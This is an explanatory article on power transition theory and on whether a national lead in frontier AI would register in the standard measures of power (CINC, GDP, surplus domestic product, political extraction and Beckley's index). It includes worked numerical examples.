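# Whether a Lead in Frontier AI Counts as Power in Power Transition Theories

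## What do power transition theories say causes great-power war?

Power transition theories are a family of explanations in international relations for the largest wars, those between the strongest states of an era. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski published the original version in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He argued that such a war becomes likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing international order catches up in power with the dominant state. Scholars who followed him have mostly measured this rise broadly, by a country's population, its people's productivity, and how much of their output the government can use for its own purposes.

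Artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to fit into this way of thinking. Suppose that one country's best AI systems are some months ahead of another's, but the two countries' populations, economies and armies have barely changed since last year. Whether the balance of power between them has changed depends on how one defines power and what effects one thinks a change in power has.

### Organski's theory

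Organski pictured world politics as a pyramid. Chadwick (2002), summarising a later textbook by members of the school, describes its four ranks. The dominant state is at the top and has the largest share of the resources that give states power. The great powers rank next, and they are its potential rivals but also help to run the system. Middle powers have influence in their own regions but cannot challenge the order as a whole, and small powers make up the rest. Realist theories instead start from anarchy, meaning that no government stands over the states, so each has to look after itself. In *Power Transition Theory*, Tammen, Kugler and Lemke say their approach differs from realism partly in its view of the system as a hierarchy and its attention to whether states accept the status quo.

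Power transition theorists call that acceptance satisfaction. Organski's encyclopedia entry *Power Transition* describes an international order as having recognised leaders, a recognised distribution of power and wealth, and recognised rules of trade, diplomacy and war. The dominant state shaped these arrangements and benefits from them. A country that industrialises late finds that others already hold the best positions. It may ask peacefully for a larger share, and Organski thought that past challengers turned to war when asking got them too little. The theory therefore defines a challenger as a great power that is both catching up with the dominant state and dissatisfied with the order. The United States took over world leadership from Britain within a single order, whereas Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union led orders that competed with the dominant one.

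Organski argued that some countries catch up with others because industrialisation started at different times and moved at different speeds in different countries. He divided the process into three stages, though he admitted that it is continuous.

In the stage of *potential power*, a country lives mainly by subsistence farming, and its government is inefficient and deals with most people only to collect taxes. Such a country may have an enormous population and still have little power. Organski's example was India in the 1960s, which other governments already treated with some deference because of the power it might have later. In the stage of *transitional growth*, productivity rises, the death rate falls, the population grows, and the central government gains control over people and resources it could not reach before. The Soviet Union had nearly finished this stage when he wrote. In the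 stage of *power maturity*, where he put the United States and western Europe, a country keeps growing in wealth and efficiency, but more slowly. Since power is relative, a mature country can lose power even while it gets richer.

In power transition theory, a challenger gains power slowly, through growth inside the country. By convention, researchers define parity as the challenger having between 80% and 120% of the dominant state's power, and overtaking as the challenger passing the dominant state. In a hypothetical case where the challenger starts at 60% of the dominant state's power and grows by 6% a year while the dominant state grows by 2%, the ratio between them rises by about 3.9% a year (1.06 divided by 1.02). The challenger reaches parity after seven and a half years, overtakes after a little more than thirteen, and exceeds the 120% limit after eighteen. Even with that large a difference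 in growth, the two states spend about a decade in the range that is dangerous according to the theory.

Organski disagreed with balance-of-power theory, the older view that rough equality keeps the peace. On that view, no state will attack if none can expect to win, and when one grows too strong, the others will join forces against it. Organski argued that peace is safest when the dominant state and its allies are far more powerful than the challenger's side, and that war is most likely when the challenger's side approaches equality. He allowed that the older theory may have fitted the age of kings, when states gained power through alliances, diplomacy and conquest, and rivals could respond in the same way. But industrial growth happens within a state, so a rival cannot cancel it by switching allies. Modern states are also not free to switch at will, because trade and military ties bind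 them into international orders that they cannot leave without great harm to themselves.

His main historical example was the century of British predominance from 1815 to 1914, which he called peaceful. But that period included the Crimean War, in which Britain fought, and the Franco-Prussian War. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* (Goldstein 1988) reproduces a table by the Finnish scholar Raimo Väyrynen that gives 246,000 battle deaths for the first and 188,000 for the second. Both are small beside the nine million it gives for the First World War, and the theory is about the largest wars. But calling the century peaceful then makes only the narrower claim that it had no general war.

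Organski also thought his theory held only from about 1750, before which no country was industrial, until perhaps 2050, by which time all countries would be. Later users of the theory tend to forget this limit.

### The test in *The War Ledger*

The 1958 argument rested on examples. Organski and Kugler (1980), in *The War Ledger*, put it to a numerical test, with gross national product as the measure of power. They sorted periods of great-power history by how power stood between the leading contenders, and then looked at which periods contained a major war. A later chapter by the same two scholars tabulates the result:

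| Power between the contenders | Periods | Periods with a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 4 | 0 |
| Parity, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Parity with overtaking | 10 | 5 |

Every one of the wars falls in a period when one contender was passing another. If one scatters five wars at random over twenty periods, no more than one to a period, all five land in those ten about once in sixty tries, so luck is not a good explanation. (The sum treats the periods as independent of one another. Stretches of history with the same few states in them are not, so the true odds are less impressive.)

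The evidence that preponderance keeps the peace is much weaker. It rests on four periods without a major war, and five wars distributed at random would miss all four more than a quarter of the time. Anyone who argues from this table that a dominant state should widen its lead to preserve peace is relying on those four periods. The table does support the claim about overtaking, although half of the overtaking cases passed without a major war.

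Organski and Kugler acknowledged that they had few cases and did not measure satisfaction. The second weakness is more serious, because satisfaction is supposed to explain why some overtakings end in war and others do not. Without that measure, their test cannot explain the five peaceful overtakings. Lemke and Werner (1996) took up this problem in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*. They describe parity as the opportunity for war and a negative view of the status quo as the willingness. They find the theory's logic compelling, but judge that earlier work had neither defined nor measured willingness adequately.

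Organski gave two different accounts of when these wars begin. In his encyclopedia entry, he wrote that challengers had started the major wars of the previous hundred years as they approached equality but before they reached it. In *The War Ledger*, he and Kugler concluded that the fighting comes after the overtaking. The two accounts imply different reasoning by the challenger. The first leaves open why a state that is gaining every year would attack while still weaker instead of waiting, and the second leaves open why the dominant state did not act while its advantage shrank. A war that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later is called a preventive war, and several neighbouring theories make it central. Bargaining theorists also object that if both governments can see the shift coming, the dominant state can make concessions as the challenger grows, so the grievances that are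 supposed to cause a great war need not build up.

In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) reviewed four decades of this work by the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who asked whether a research programme's revisions lead to new testable predictions or only patch up old failures. Their overall verdict was favourable, with a large exception. The parts they listed as showing signs of degeneration included the treatment of when transition wars start, who starts them, and the causal mechanism behind them. A correlation between overtaking and war might be enough for judging how worried to be about the next thirty years, but it helps much less with a new kind of advantage, because without a mechanism one cannot say whether that advantage would start the same process.

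Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject the theory almost entirely. They find that the kind of hegemony it assumes has almost never existed, and that power transitions are very rare, have mostly been peaceful, and seldom result from different rates of economic growth. They also find that transitions more often result from wars than cause them.

This last point conflicts with another finding in *The War Ledger*, where Organski and Kugler report that the losers of major wars make up their losses in less than two decades, after which all the combatants stand about where they would have stood without a war. If that is right, wars do not change the ranking of states for long, so they can hardly be the usual cause of lasting transitions. Part of the disagreement is surely over definitions. After 1945, Germany quickly recovered its output but not its army, its territory or its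 freedom of action, so whether it regained its power depends on which of these one counts. People who agree on every fact about a lead in AI can likewise disagree about whether it is a change in power.

### The relatives

Other theories also hold that shifts in relative power cause great wars, but differ on nearly everything else. Robert Gilpin, whose work Goldstein places in the same school, starts from the fact that power grows unevenly among states. As it does, the distribution of power stops matching the order that an earlier distribution produced. A state tries to change that order when it expects the gains to exceed the losses. Historically, the main means of change has been what Gilpin called hegemonic war, a war to reorder the whole system.

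George Modelski and William Thompson see a cycle of world leadership, roughly a century long, in which Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain (twice) and the United States have in turn kept order in the global system, each after a generation of global war. They count five of these wars, from the Italian wars that began in 1494 to the two world wars, which they treat as one.

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that the state most likely to start a major war is a militarily superior one that is declining and expects the decline to be deep and hard to reverse. The rising state has strong reason to wait because it can expect to be in a better position later.

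These scholars define power differently. Thompson, for instance, measured it by shares of the world's naval capability. Goldstein reports that by this measure the United States passed Britain in 1941, two years into the Second World War. By total output, it had passed Britain in the nineteenth century. The same overtaking therefore came either decades before the world wars or during the second, so a theory about whether war comes before or after an overtaking can be right under one measure and wrong under the other. If the two measures can give dates more than forty years apart for the two best-documented economies of the period, one should not expect AI to have an obvious place in a measure of power.

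### What it would mean for an AI lead to count

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike older programs that did a single job, such as playing chess or reading postcodes, a general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and suggest the next step in an experiment. A system at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next.

An AI lead is one country's advantage over another in frontier AI. People measure it in months of lag (how long the follower takes to match the leader's best system), capability scores (the gap between the two countries' current best systems on the same tests), or computing power (how many advanced chips each country has for training and running such systems). These measures can disagree, because a country could have a system nearly as good as the leader's but be able to run far fewer copies of it.

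A lag in months is also easy to misread, because it measures how far behind a country is, not how long it will stay behind. A country that is seven months behind might stay seven months behind for ten years, in which case the lead would last as long as the passage through parity in the invented example above, or it might catch up by next spring. The gap in capability after a seven-month lag also depends on how quickly systems improve. It is wide when they improve quickly and negligible when they hardly improve at all.

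None of these quantities is in the units that power transition theorists use. Those theorists mostly compare whole countries, by gross domestic product or by an index such as the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). Saying that an AI lead "counts as power" could therefore mean any of three things, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion.

One way a lead in frontier AI could count as power is by being part of the measure. Steel production is a component of the CINC, so a country that makes more steel scores higher, whatever it does with the steel. A scholar could likewise add model quality or chips to the index. This would be a choice of definition, and whether it is a good one depends on whether the new index is better at identifying the dangerous periods.

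Another view is that the lead changes the quantities used to measure power without being one of them. If better AI made workers more productive, national output would rise. If it helped a government collect taxes or mobilise people, political capacity would rise, which is the school's term for a government's ability to draw resources from its society and use them for its aims. Researchers could record these changes without amending the theory or even mentioning AI. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, takes this view. It criticises treating AI as a discrete capability or as one sector among others, and argues that power transition theory suits the subject because a general-purpose technology affects the demographic, economic and political inputs from which the theory already derives power. The argument is conceptual, and although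 AI can plausibly affect these inputs, it is harder to say how much and how soon.

The third possibility is that the lead produces the behaviour that the theories predict. Governments might arm, make concessions, seek allies or attack because of an AI lead, even if no index of national power had changed. This possibility would matter the most of the three in practice. It would also be a problem for the theory, because it would suggest that the indices leave out whatever governments respond to.

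Power transition theorists have already considered a similar case, nuclear weapons. *The War Ledger* concludes that these weapons did not change the structure of power on which international politics rests, although most people think they transformed relations between great powers. It also concludes that states in nuclear confrontations did not behave as deterrence theory predicts. The claim about behaviour is empirical, and many scholars of deterrence would dispute it. The claim about structure depends partly on how power is measured. If power is gross national product, then by definition a warhead can change the distribution of power only through its effect on the economy. An AI lead might be discounted for the same reason, so anyone who reports that it "does not count" should say whether that is an empirical finding or a consequence of the measure.

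The classic theory also differs from the present case because it is about a challenger that gains on the dominant state. Most observers think that the United States, the dominant state, leads in AI, with China behind it. Organski foresaw China's rise as early as 1958, although *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* (Kim and Gates 2015) points out that he was cautious about predicting a great-power war between China and the United States. If the AI lead does add to American power, it should delay parity, or move a challenger already inside the parity band back out of it. If China closes the gap in AI, that removes an American advantage, but it brings the overtaking nearer only to the extent that the advantage had added to American power.

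In the encyclopedia entry, after describing mature powers and their slow relative decline, Organski remarked that automation might give such countries "a further burst of power" and prolong their superiority. In the same sentence, he predicted that automation would eventually destroy the nation-state and open the way to other forms of political organisation, in which case his theory would no longer apply because it ranks nation-states. He did not estimate how large the burst of power might be or how long it might last.

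## Where would an AI lead appear in the standard measures of power?

Organski's remark about automation was a guess about economic growth, which social scientists can measure. If frontier AI were giving the United States a burst of power, one would expect it to appear in the measures his successors use to rank countries. There are five main measures, and each has a formula that can be used to work out how an AI lead could affect it.

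Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, compared four of the five measures for the great powers since 1980. They belong to the power transition school, and include Jacek Kugler, who wrote *The War Ledger* with Organski. Of the four measures, they prefer the one they devised, but they are open about how much the results differ.

### The Composite Index of National Capability

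J. David Singer and two colleagues introduced the CINC in 1972 for statistical research on the causes of war. The project that maintains it explains the calculation in Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*. For each year, one adds up the world total of six quantities, works out each state's share of each total, and averages the six shares:

A state's score on the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) is the average of its shares of the world total in six categories: total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption.

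A state would score 1 if it had all the world's people, soldiers, steel and so on. The highest score on record is that of the United States in 1945, according to the *cow_nmc* manual page of peacesciencer, a software package for conflict research.

Fisunoglu and colleagues cite older work which found that changing the CINC's equal weights, crude as they look, makes no meaningful difference, and that adding nuclear weapons as a seventh component makes only a marginal one. They object instead to the index's results. By the CINC, China passed the United States in 1995 and is now far ahead, which few people would accept. The index also put the Soviet Union much too high before it collapsed, because the Soviet government devoted so much of a weaker economy to its armed forces. And because the scores are shares, they can shift when states appear or disappear, even if nothing has changed in the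 countries being compared.

China makes more than half of the world's steel, which alone adds almost 0.09 to its high CINC score. Steel production would have been a fair sign in 1900 of who could build railways and battleships, but the case for giving it a sixth of the weight is less obvious in 2026.

An AI lead could raise a country's score on this index in only a few ways. Data centres use energy, and a government that buys AI systems for its armed forces spends money on them. Some improvements would lower the score, such as using AI to field an equally good army with fewer soldiers, or using more efficient chips to do the same computing with less electricity.

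An AI lead would appear most directly in energy use. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 for all purposes, including AI. Total world energy use is roughly 170,000 terawatt-hours a year. Estimates of that total differ by perhaps 10% depending on the accounting method, too little to affect this comparison.

- Data centres as a share of the energy component: 485 ÷ 170,000 = 0.29%.
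- Their share of the whole index: 0.29% ÷ 6 = 0.05%, or about 0.0005 on the scale from 0 to 1.

That figure covers every data centre on Earth, so a country with half of them would gain about 0.00024. The CINC uses primary energy, which includes the heat that power stations lose when they make electricity. A generous allowance for this might triple the figures, but they would still be tiny. By comparison, an extra 1% of world military spending adds about 0.0017 to a state's score.

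The dataset's list of corrections shows that Russia's military personnel for 2000 was once mistyped as 15200 instead of 1004. Correcting the entry cut Russia's score for that year from 0.11 to 0.05. That change is about forty times as large as the effect all the world's data centres would have on the index, even using the tripled figure.

The current version of the data also stops at 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so no formula applied to it could reflect later developments in AI.

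### Gross domestic product

Organski himself used national output. A country's output is its population multiplied by output per person, so one number covers both how many people there are and how productive they are. The argument for stopping there is that money is fungible: a government that feels threatened can move resources from consumer goods to weapons, so there is no need to count the weapons separately. Researchers have since replaced gross national product with gross domestic product (GDP), which leaves out income earned abroad. The usual formula is

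GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

GDP also has practical advantages. Economic historians have estimated it as far back as two thousand years ago, and forecasters project it decades ahead. Fisunoglu and colleagues recommend it for long-term work for these reasons, although they object that it leaves out politics. Two equally rich countries score the same even if only one of their governments can tax or mobilise its people.

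GDP is also less precise than it looks. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of Nigeria. The country's GDP grew by 89% overnight in 2014 when statisticians updated the base of their estimates, but nobody thought it had become almost twice as powerful.

The larger difficulty with GDP is the choice of currency conversion. Researchers can convert yuan into dollars at the market exchange rate or at purchasing power parity (PPP), the rate at which a basket of goods would cost the same in both countries. Many things are cheaper in China, so PPP makes its economy look much bigger. Fisunoglu and colleagues prefer PPP, and find that China passed the United States around 2015 on that basis. China's economy is still smaller at market rates.

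The gap between the market-rate and PPP measures has become more awkward. Zee News' *China is not catching up with America, It is falling further behind* (2026) reports the International Monetary Fund's market-rate figures from April 2026. For PPP, Statistics Times (2026) uses the previous edition of the Fund's data, from October 2025, in which China would be ahead by 11.7 trillion international dollars in 2026. American output is the same on both measures because the US dollar is the reference currency, so China's output would be about 44 trillion. The shares below use the world totals in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026).

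| GDP in 2026 | United States | China | China as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | $32.4 trillion (26% of world) | $20.9 trillion (17%) | 65% |
| Purchasing power parity | $32.4 trillion (15% of world) | about $44 trillion (20%) | about 136% |

China's economy is still below the parity band of 80% to 120% at market rates, but already above it at PPP. Neither measure puts the two countries in the dangerous range in 2026, but the first implies that the danger lies ahead and the second that it has passed. Given a difference this large, where AI belongs in the measure is probably not the most pressing problem.

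The better basis depends on what a government is buying. It pays soldiers and builders at domestic prices, which favours PPP, but it buys foreign machinery, including chips, at world prices, which favours market rates. The market-rate figure of 65% is therefore probably a better measure of the ability to acquire computing power from abroad than the PPP figure of 136%.

An AI lead can raise GDP in more ways than it can raise a CINC score. Building a data centre counts as investment, though the value of any imported chips is subtracted as imports. Sales of AI services count as consumption, government spending or exports, depending on who buys them. Most important, if AI makes workers elsewhere in the economy more productive, GDP includes their extra output.

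Some of this is already happening in investment. According to ECNS's *IMF upgrades China's growth forecast to 4.5%* (2026), IMF economists wrote in January 2026 that American investment in information technology had reached its highest share of output since 2001. But GDP also includes the rest of the economy. The IMF reports that in the last quarter of 2025, American technology spending kept growing strongly while overall economic growth fell to an annual rate of 0.5%, because a government shutdown had temporarily cut public spending.

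The same economists thought that AI might raise world activity by about 0.3%, or roughly $380 billion, above their baseline if the productivity gains came through. Even in the unlikely case that all of that gain went to the United States, the market-rate ratio would move from 64.5% to 63.8%. The Fund's forecast of the American lead in 2026 changed by about $300 billion between its October 2025 and April 2026 editions, so an AI effect of the size forecasters considered in January would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary revision.

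Newer forecasts change this only slightly. Associated Press' *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026) gives 2026 growth as 2.3% for the United States and 4.5% for China in the IMF's October outlook. On those numbers, the United States, which has the AI lead, still grows more slowly than China, though it may well be growing faster than it would have without AI.

### Output that a government can use

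The other three measures start from GDP and adjust it because a government cannot use all of a country's output.

Therese Anders and two co-authors proposed surplus domestic product in 2020. People have to eat before a state can arm them, so the measure subtracts a subsistence allowance of three dollars a day for each person, in 2011 PPP dollars:

SDP = GDP − (365 × $3 × population).

The allowance is $1,095 a head, or about $0.4 trillion for the United States and $1.5 trillion for China. Both amounts are small relative to the countries' economies, so SDP and GDP give similar comparisons of the two. Using SDP makes a real difference for India, where many people live near subsistence. Fisunoglu and colleagues doubt the premise, citing North Vietnam, which was far poorer than South Vietnam but mobilised its people very effectively.

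AI affects SDP only through its effect on output. Because SDP subtracts an allowance for each person from output, a gain in output would raise surplus by a larger percentage in a poor country. If output per person were twice the allowance, 10% more output would mean 20% more surplus. In the United States, output is so far above the allowance that 10% more output gives only slightly more than 10% more surplus.

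Fisunoglu and colleagues' own measure multiplies GDP by what they call absolute political extraction (APE), a number between 0 and 1 that stands for political capacity. It has two parts:

APE = (actual tax take ÷ highest feasible tax take) × life expectancy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

They estimate the highest feasible take statistically, from features of the economy such as mining, agriculture, exports and education. The first part of APE is the share of that maximum the government actually collects. The second, a life-expectancy score, is meant to show whether people get anything back. A government that collected 80% of the feasible maximum and had a life-expectancy score of 0.9 would have an APE of 0.72, so a GDP of $30 trillion would count as $21.6 trillion.

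By this measure, China approached parity with the United States around 2019, partly because America's APE declined, and declined faster after 2010. That decline may not have been a loss of power. A government that taxes lightly because voters want it to might still be able to tax more in an emergency, but the formula treats it the same as one that can't collect.

Because of the tax term, output that the government can't tax adds nothing to power on this measure. GDP multiplied by taxes as a share of GDP is tax revenue, so the measure is close to total revenue, adjusted for health and for how much tax it was feasible to collect. If AI raised output by 10% but all of the gain went to firms that paid no extra tax, GDP would be 10% higher, the tax share would be about 9% lower, and the product of the two would not change. AI might also help a government collect taxes or keep people alive longer,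 but that is a separate question about political capacity.

Michael Beckley proposed the last of the five in a 2018 article. Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, argues that gross indicators such as population and GDP mislead, and that one should look at net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities. Among the CINC's results, he objects to the finding that Israel has always been one of the weakest countries in the Middle East. Since full balance sheets of nations are hard to draw up for every year, he uses a shortcut:

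Beckley's measure = GDP × GDP per person = GDP² ÷ population.

The GDP figure stands for size and the per-person figure for efficiency. With the GDP figures above and populations of about 340 million for the United States and 1.4 billion for China, China's score is around 10% of the American one at market rates and 45% at PPP. Neither is close to equality, so on this measure the transition looks a long way off.

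Beckley's measure would also respond most strongly to AI that raised productivity, because GDP enters it twice. With population unchanged, 10% more output raises the score by 21%. The score also rises if output stays the same and the population shrinks, even though Organski considered a large population the foundation of power. The only justification for squaring GDP is that it gives sensible rankings.

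### How far the measures agree

Fisunoglu and colleagues calculate how closely four of these measures move together, first by comparing their levels and then by comparing how much each changes from one year to the next. (A correlation of 1 means that two series move in perfect step, and 0 means that one is no guide to the other.)

| Pair of measures | Levels | Yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| CINC and GDP | 0.62 | 0.58 |
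| CINC and SDP | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| CINC and GDP × APE | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| GDP and SDP | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| GDP and GDP × APE | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| SDP and GDP × APE | 0.95 | 0.46 |

In levels, the three measures based on GDP are nearly interchangeable. They all show that the United States is large and that India was much smaller, which raises the correlations between them. Yearly changes are a harder test, and the correlations drop considerably. Yearly changes in the CINC and the school's own measure are almost uncorrelated, so knowing that a country gained power in a given year by one measure barely helps predict whether it gained by the other.

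Power transition theory is about changes in power, and an AI lead would have to show up in the standard measures as a change, probably a small one at first.

SDP is GDP minus an allowance that barely moves from year to year for most great powers, so yearly changes in the two should correlate almost perfectly, but the correlation is only 0.73. Most of the shortfall presumably comes from the underlying data, since Fisunoglu and colleagues mention that the SDP series averages over several years. If yearly changes in two such similar measures differ this much, an AI contribution of a few tenths of a per cent would be indistinguishable from noise. AI's contribution would show up only if it built up over many years or was very large.

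### A better model with nothing else changed

Suppose an American company finishes training a model and finds that it is far better than any other. This extends the company's lead over the best Chinese system from six months to twelve. The company has not released the model, and nobody outside has used it.

None of the five measures changes. The CINC does not change because there are as many people, soldiers and tonnes of steel as the day before, and training a worse model would have used the same electricity. GDP does include the work, because national accountants treat a company's own research and software as investment, but they value it at what it cost to produce. A billion dollars spent on the best model in the world therefore adds the same amount as a billion spent on a failure. SDP, GDP × APE and Beckley's measure are calculated only from GDP, population, taxes and life expectancy,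 so if those have not changed, neither have the three measures.

Suppose a Chinese company then catches up in the spring, or steals the trained model. The lead disappears, and again none of the five measures changes.

An AI lead in the first of the three senses does not count as power in any of these measures. A lead in the second sense can count, but almost entirely through what people produce with it, plus whatever a government spends on it.

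### Adding technology to the measure

One response is to build a better index, an idea older than modern AI. In *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age* (2000), Tellis and colleagues at RAND suspected that post-industrial society had transformed the traditional bases of power, in which case the old indices needed replacing. Chinese strategists have calculated "comprehensive national power" since the 1980s, counting science and technology alongside the economy and the armed forces. Harvard's Belfer Center published an index of critical and emerging technologies in 2025 that includes AI. The Global Power Index, from the University of Denver's Korbel School, is also meant to be broader than either the CINC or GDP.

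The case for adding computing power to the CINC is quite good. The index includes steel production because steel once stood for the ability to make modern weapons, and a scholar designing the index today would at least consider computing power. It seems arbitrary to count steel and leave out the chips in data centres.

A technology index may not favour the country that leads in AI. ITIF (2023), an American think tank on innovation policy, judged that China had already passed the United States in total innovation and advanced-industry output, and was getting close in proportion to its size. American companies had the best AI systems at the time. Adding "technology" to an index to capture an American AI lead might therefore raise China's score instead.

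The weights are a further problem. *Economic capability 2035* (2026), one indicator in the power index of Australia's Lowy Institute, applies Beckley's formula to GDP forecasts for 2035 and has a weight of 0.83%. A country that rose from the bottom of that indicator to the top would gain less than one point out of a hundred overall. That may be about right, but it is hard to say what evidence would show that the weight should be 0.4% or 5% instead.

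A small example shows how much can depend on such choices. Suppose that on an index like the CINC the United States scores 0.13 and China 0.23, and that a scholar adds a component for shares of the world's AI computing power, in which the United States has 70% and China 15%. (All of these numbers are made up for the purpose.)

- With a weight of one-seventh for AI, the United States scores 0.211 and China 0.219, so China is ahead.
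- With a weight of one-sixth, the United States scores 0.225 and China 0.217, so the United States is ahead.

If the scholar instead scores the quality of the best models, and the United States has a 30% share to its rival's 28%, AI would need a weight of about 83% for the United States to pull ahead overall. Whether an overtaking has occurred depends on which kind of AI lead is measured and on whether AI gets a weight of a sixth or a seventh, a choice that no fact about the world could settle.

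Changing the weights of the CINC's six existing components makes little difference because large industrial states tend to have a lot of all six. An AI component, however, could be distributed very differently, in which case its weight would matter a great deal.

Kitchen argues more generally that there is no common unit for adding different kinds of power, so people who build an index choose the components and weights more or less arbitrarily and then check whether the ranking looks right. Power transition theorists also judge measures this way. Fisunoglu and colleagues reject the CINC largely because few people would agree that China overtook the United States in 1995. They are probably right, but if scholars choose a measure because it matches what they already believed about who was powerful, it can't be independent evidence for that belief.

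He is mainly addressing governments, though, and he accepts that an aggregate can be a useful starting point for scholars who study the causes of major war. He advises governments to assess power one domain at a time, and to say in each case how the thing they count is supposed to produce an effect. Before collecting any numbers on AI, they would have to decide whether an advantage comes from rank, the size of the gap, or distance from the frontier. This advice is sensible, but power transition theory cannot simply adopt it, because a theory about one country overtaking another needs a single scale on which to compare them.

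In principle, one could choose the weights from evidence, by asking which index best picks out the periods in which great-power wars happened. This doesn't work for AI, because frontier AI did not exist in any of the twenty periods that Organski and Kugler tested. Every country's AI component would have been zero throughout, so a weight of one-half would fit history exactly as well as a weight of zero. Anyone who adds AI to the index today is relying on an argument about the future, and should give that argument instead of presenting the new index as a measurement.

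### Is leaving it out a mistake?

The obvious defence of the standard measures is that an unused lead is not yet power. Kitchen compares a capability to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf, which can make someone drunk only if they drink it. On this view, the measures should not change while the model in the example above remains unreleased.

As it stands, this defence would also exclude most of what the measures already count. The CINC includes farmers who will never be soldiers and steel that goes into washing machines, and GDP includes services such as haircuts. The case for using GDP was that a government could turn ordinary output into military strength if it had to. If unused potential counts in the form of people and steel, one can't exclude AI merely because it is unused.

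An AI lead differs from a resource like population in how long it lasts and how surely a government could convert it into national strength. A country with 300 million people this year will have about that many next year, and governments have known for centuries how to turn people into armies. A lead of some months in model quality might be gone before the next annual figures come out, and nobody has much experience of converting one. A theory about changes that take decades can reasonably leave out such an advantage until it has affected something more durable. If the lead does raise output, all four measures based on GDP will include the gain without any amendment, and Beckley's will count it twice.

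The defence is weaker for computing power. Chips and data centres are physical assets that take years to build up and can be redirected from one task to another, which makes them much more like steel mills than test scores. GDP includes spending on them as it happens but not a country's accumulated stock. This gap would matter more if a government could one day use that stock to do things that would otherwise require a larger population or economy.

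The standard measures could also miss military uses of AI that need little money. If better software made an existing force much more effective, neither GDP nor military spending would show it, and the CINC score might even fall if the force then needed fewer people. The measures would then be wrong about something they are meant to capture. The classic answer, that such superiority must eventually rest on a superior economy, is an empirical claim that could be false and can't be settled using the formulas.

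## Can AI change population, productivity and political capacity?

Power transition theory identifies three sources of power: population, productivity and political capacity. If the standard measures would register an AI lead mainly indirectly, these are the obvious places to look for its effects. The preprint *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* examines how AI might change the ways countries gain these capacities.

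How long AI could delay an overtaking depends on whether it raises the dominant state's output once or raises its growth rate. In the earlier example, the challenger grew by 6% a year and the dominant state by 2%, and the challenger overtook after a little more than thirteen years. If AI gave the dominant state a one-off 10% rise in output, the overtaking would come two and a half years later. If AI raised its growth from 2% to 3% a year, the delay would be four and a half years. The dominant state would have to grow as fast as the challenger to prevent the overtaking altogether.

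### Population

The theory expects very populous countries to eventually overtake smaller rivals because industrialisation can raise output per person almost anywhere. Once a late starter has caught up in productivity, population determines which economy is larger. A country with four times as many people as its rival needs only a quarter of the rival's productivity for the two economies to be equal.

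World Politics Review's *A Second Tour Through the ‘Second World’* recounts how Organski, when China was still a poor agrarian country, used this reasoning to predict that it would dwarf Russia. *The politics of population* (Kugler and Swaminathan, 2006) projected that, with high political capacity, China would displace the United States by the end of this century and India would join the dominant powers.

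Falling birth rates have since weakened that prediction, independently of AI. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, use the United Nations' 2024 forecast, in which China's population falls from 1.42 billion to 639 million by 2100 while the American population rises from 345 million to 421 million. China would go from having about four times as many people as the United States to about one and a half times as many. The American increase depends on immigration, and with none after 2025, the United States would have 268 million people in 2100. An interview in Tufts Now (2026) cites falling fertility as one reason there are no rising powers now, because development itself shrinks the workforce and the supply of recruits.

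AI could weaken the prediction further. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that the ability to automate labour could become the source of economic competitiveness. A country could then add workers by adding computers. *National Power After AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that major innovations change the value of what countries already have, as railways did for countries rich in the ingredients of steel. On this view, AI might make a huge population less of an asset.

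To see when computing power would outweigh headcount, suppose that

effective labour = human workers + AI workers,

where an AI worker is whatever amount of computing does one person's work. A small country has 200 million human workers and a large one has 800 million, equally productive. The small country owns 70% of the world's AI workers and the large one the other 30%. (These numbers are invented.)

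| AI workers in the world | Small country's effective labour | Large country's effective labour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 million | 800 million |
| 100 million | 270 million | 830 million |
| 1.5 billion | 1.25 billion | 1.25 billion |
| 15 billion | 10.7 billion | 5.3 billion |

The small country draws level when it has 600 million more AI workers than the large one, enough to offset its smaller population. Until then, its 70% share of computing power is a large lead but hardly affects the comparison. As the number of AI workers grows far beyond that point, population matters little and the ratio between the two countries approaches 70 to 30.

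A lead in the quality of AI systems would have the same kind of effect as a larger stock of chips. If the two countries had equal computing power but the small country's systems did 50% more work per chip, the small country would have 60% of the AI workers, and the break-even point would rise to 3 billion.

The example assumes that an AI worker can replace a person in any job. Suppose instead that 40% of work still needs people, because it is physical or because customers and courts insist on them, and that the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. Even if the small country put all 200 million of its people into that 40% and left the rest to machines, its effective labour could not exceed 500 million (200 ÷ 0.4). The large country has 800 million without any AI. The small country can overtake it only if less than a quarter of the work needs people, however many chips it buys.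 Real economies are more flexible than this, since they can do without some services when those become expensive. Still, even a modest share of work that needs people can preserve much of the advantage of a large population, so a good deal depends on how much physical work robots can do.

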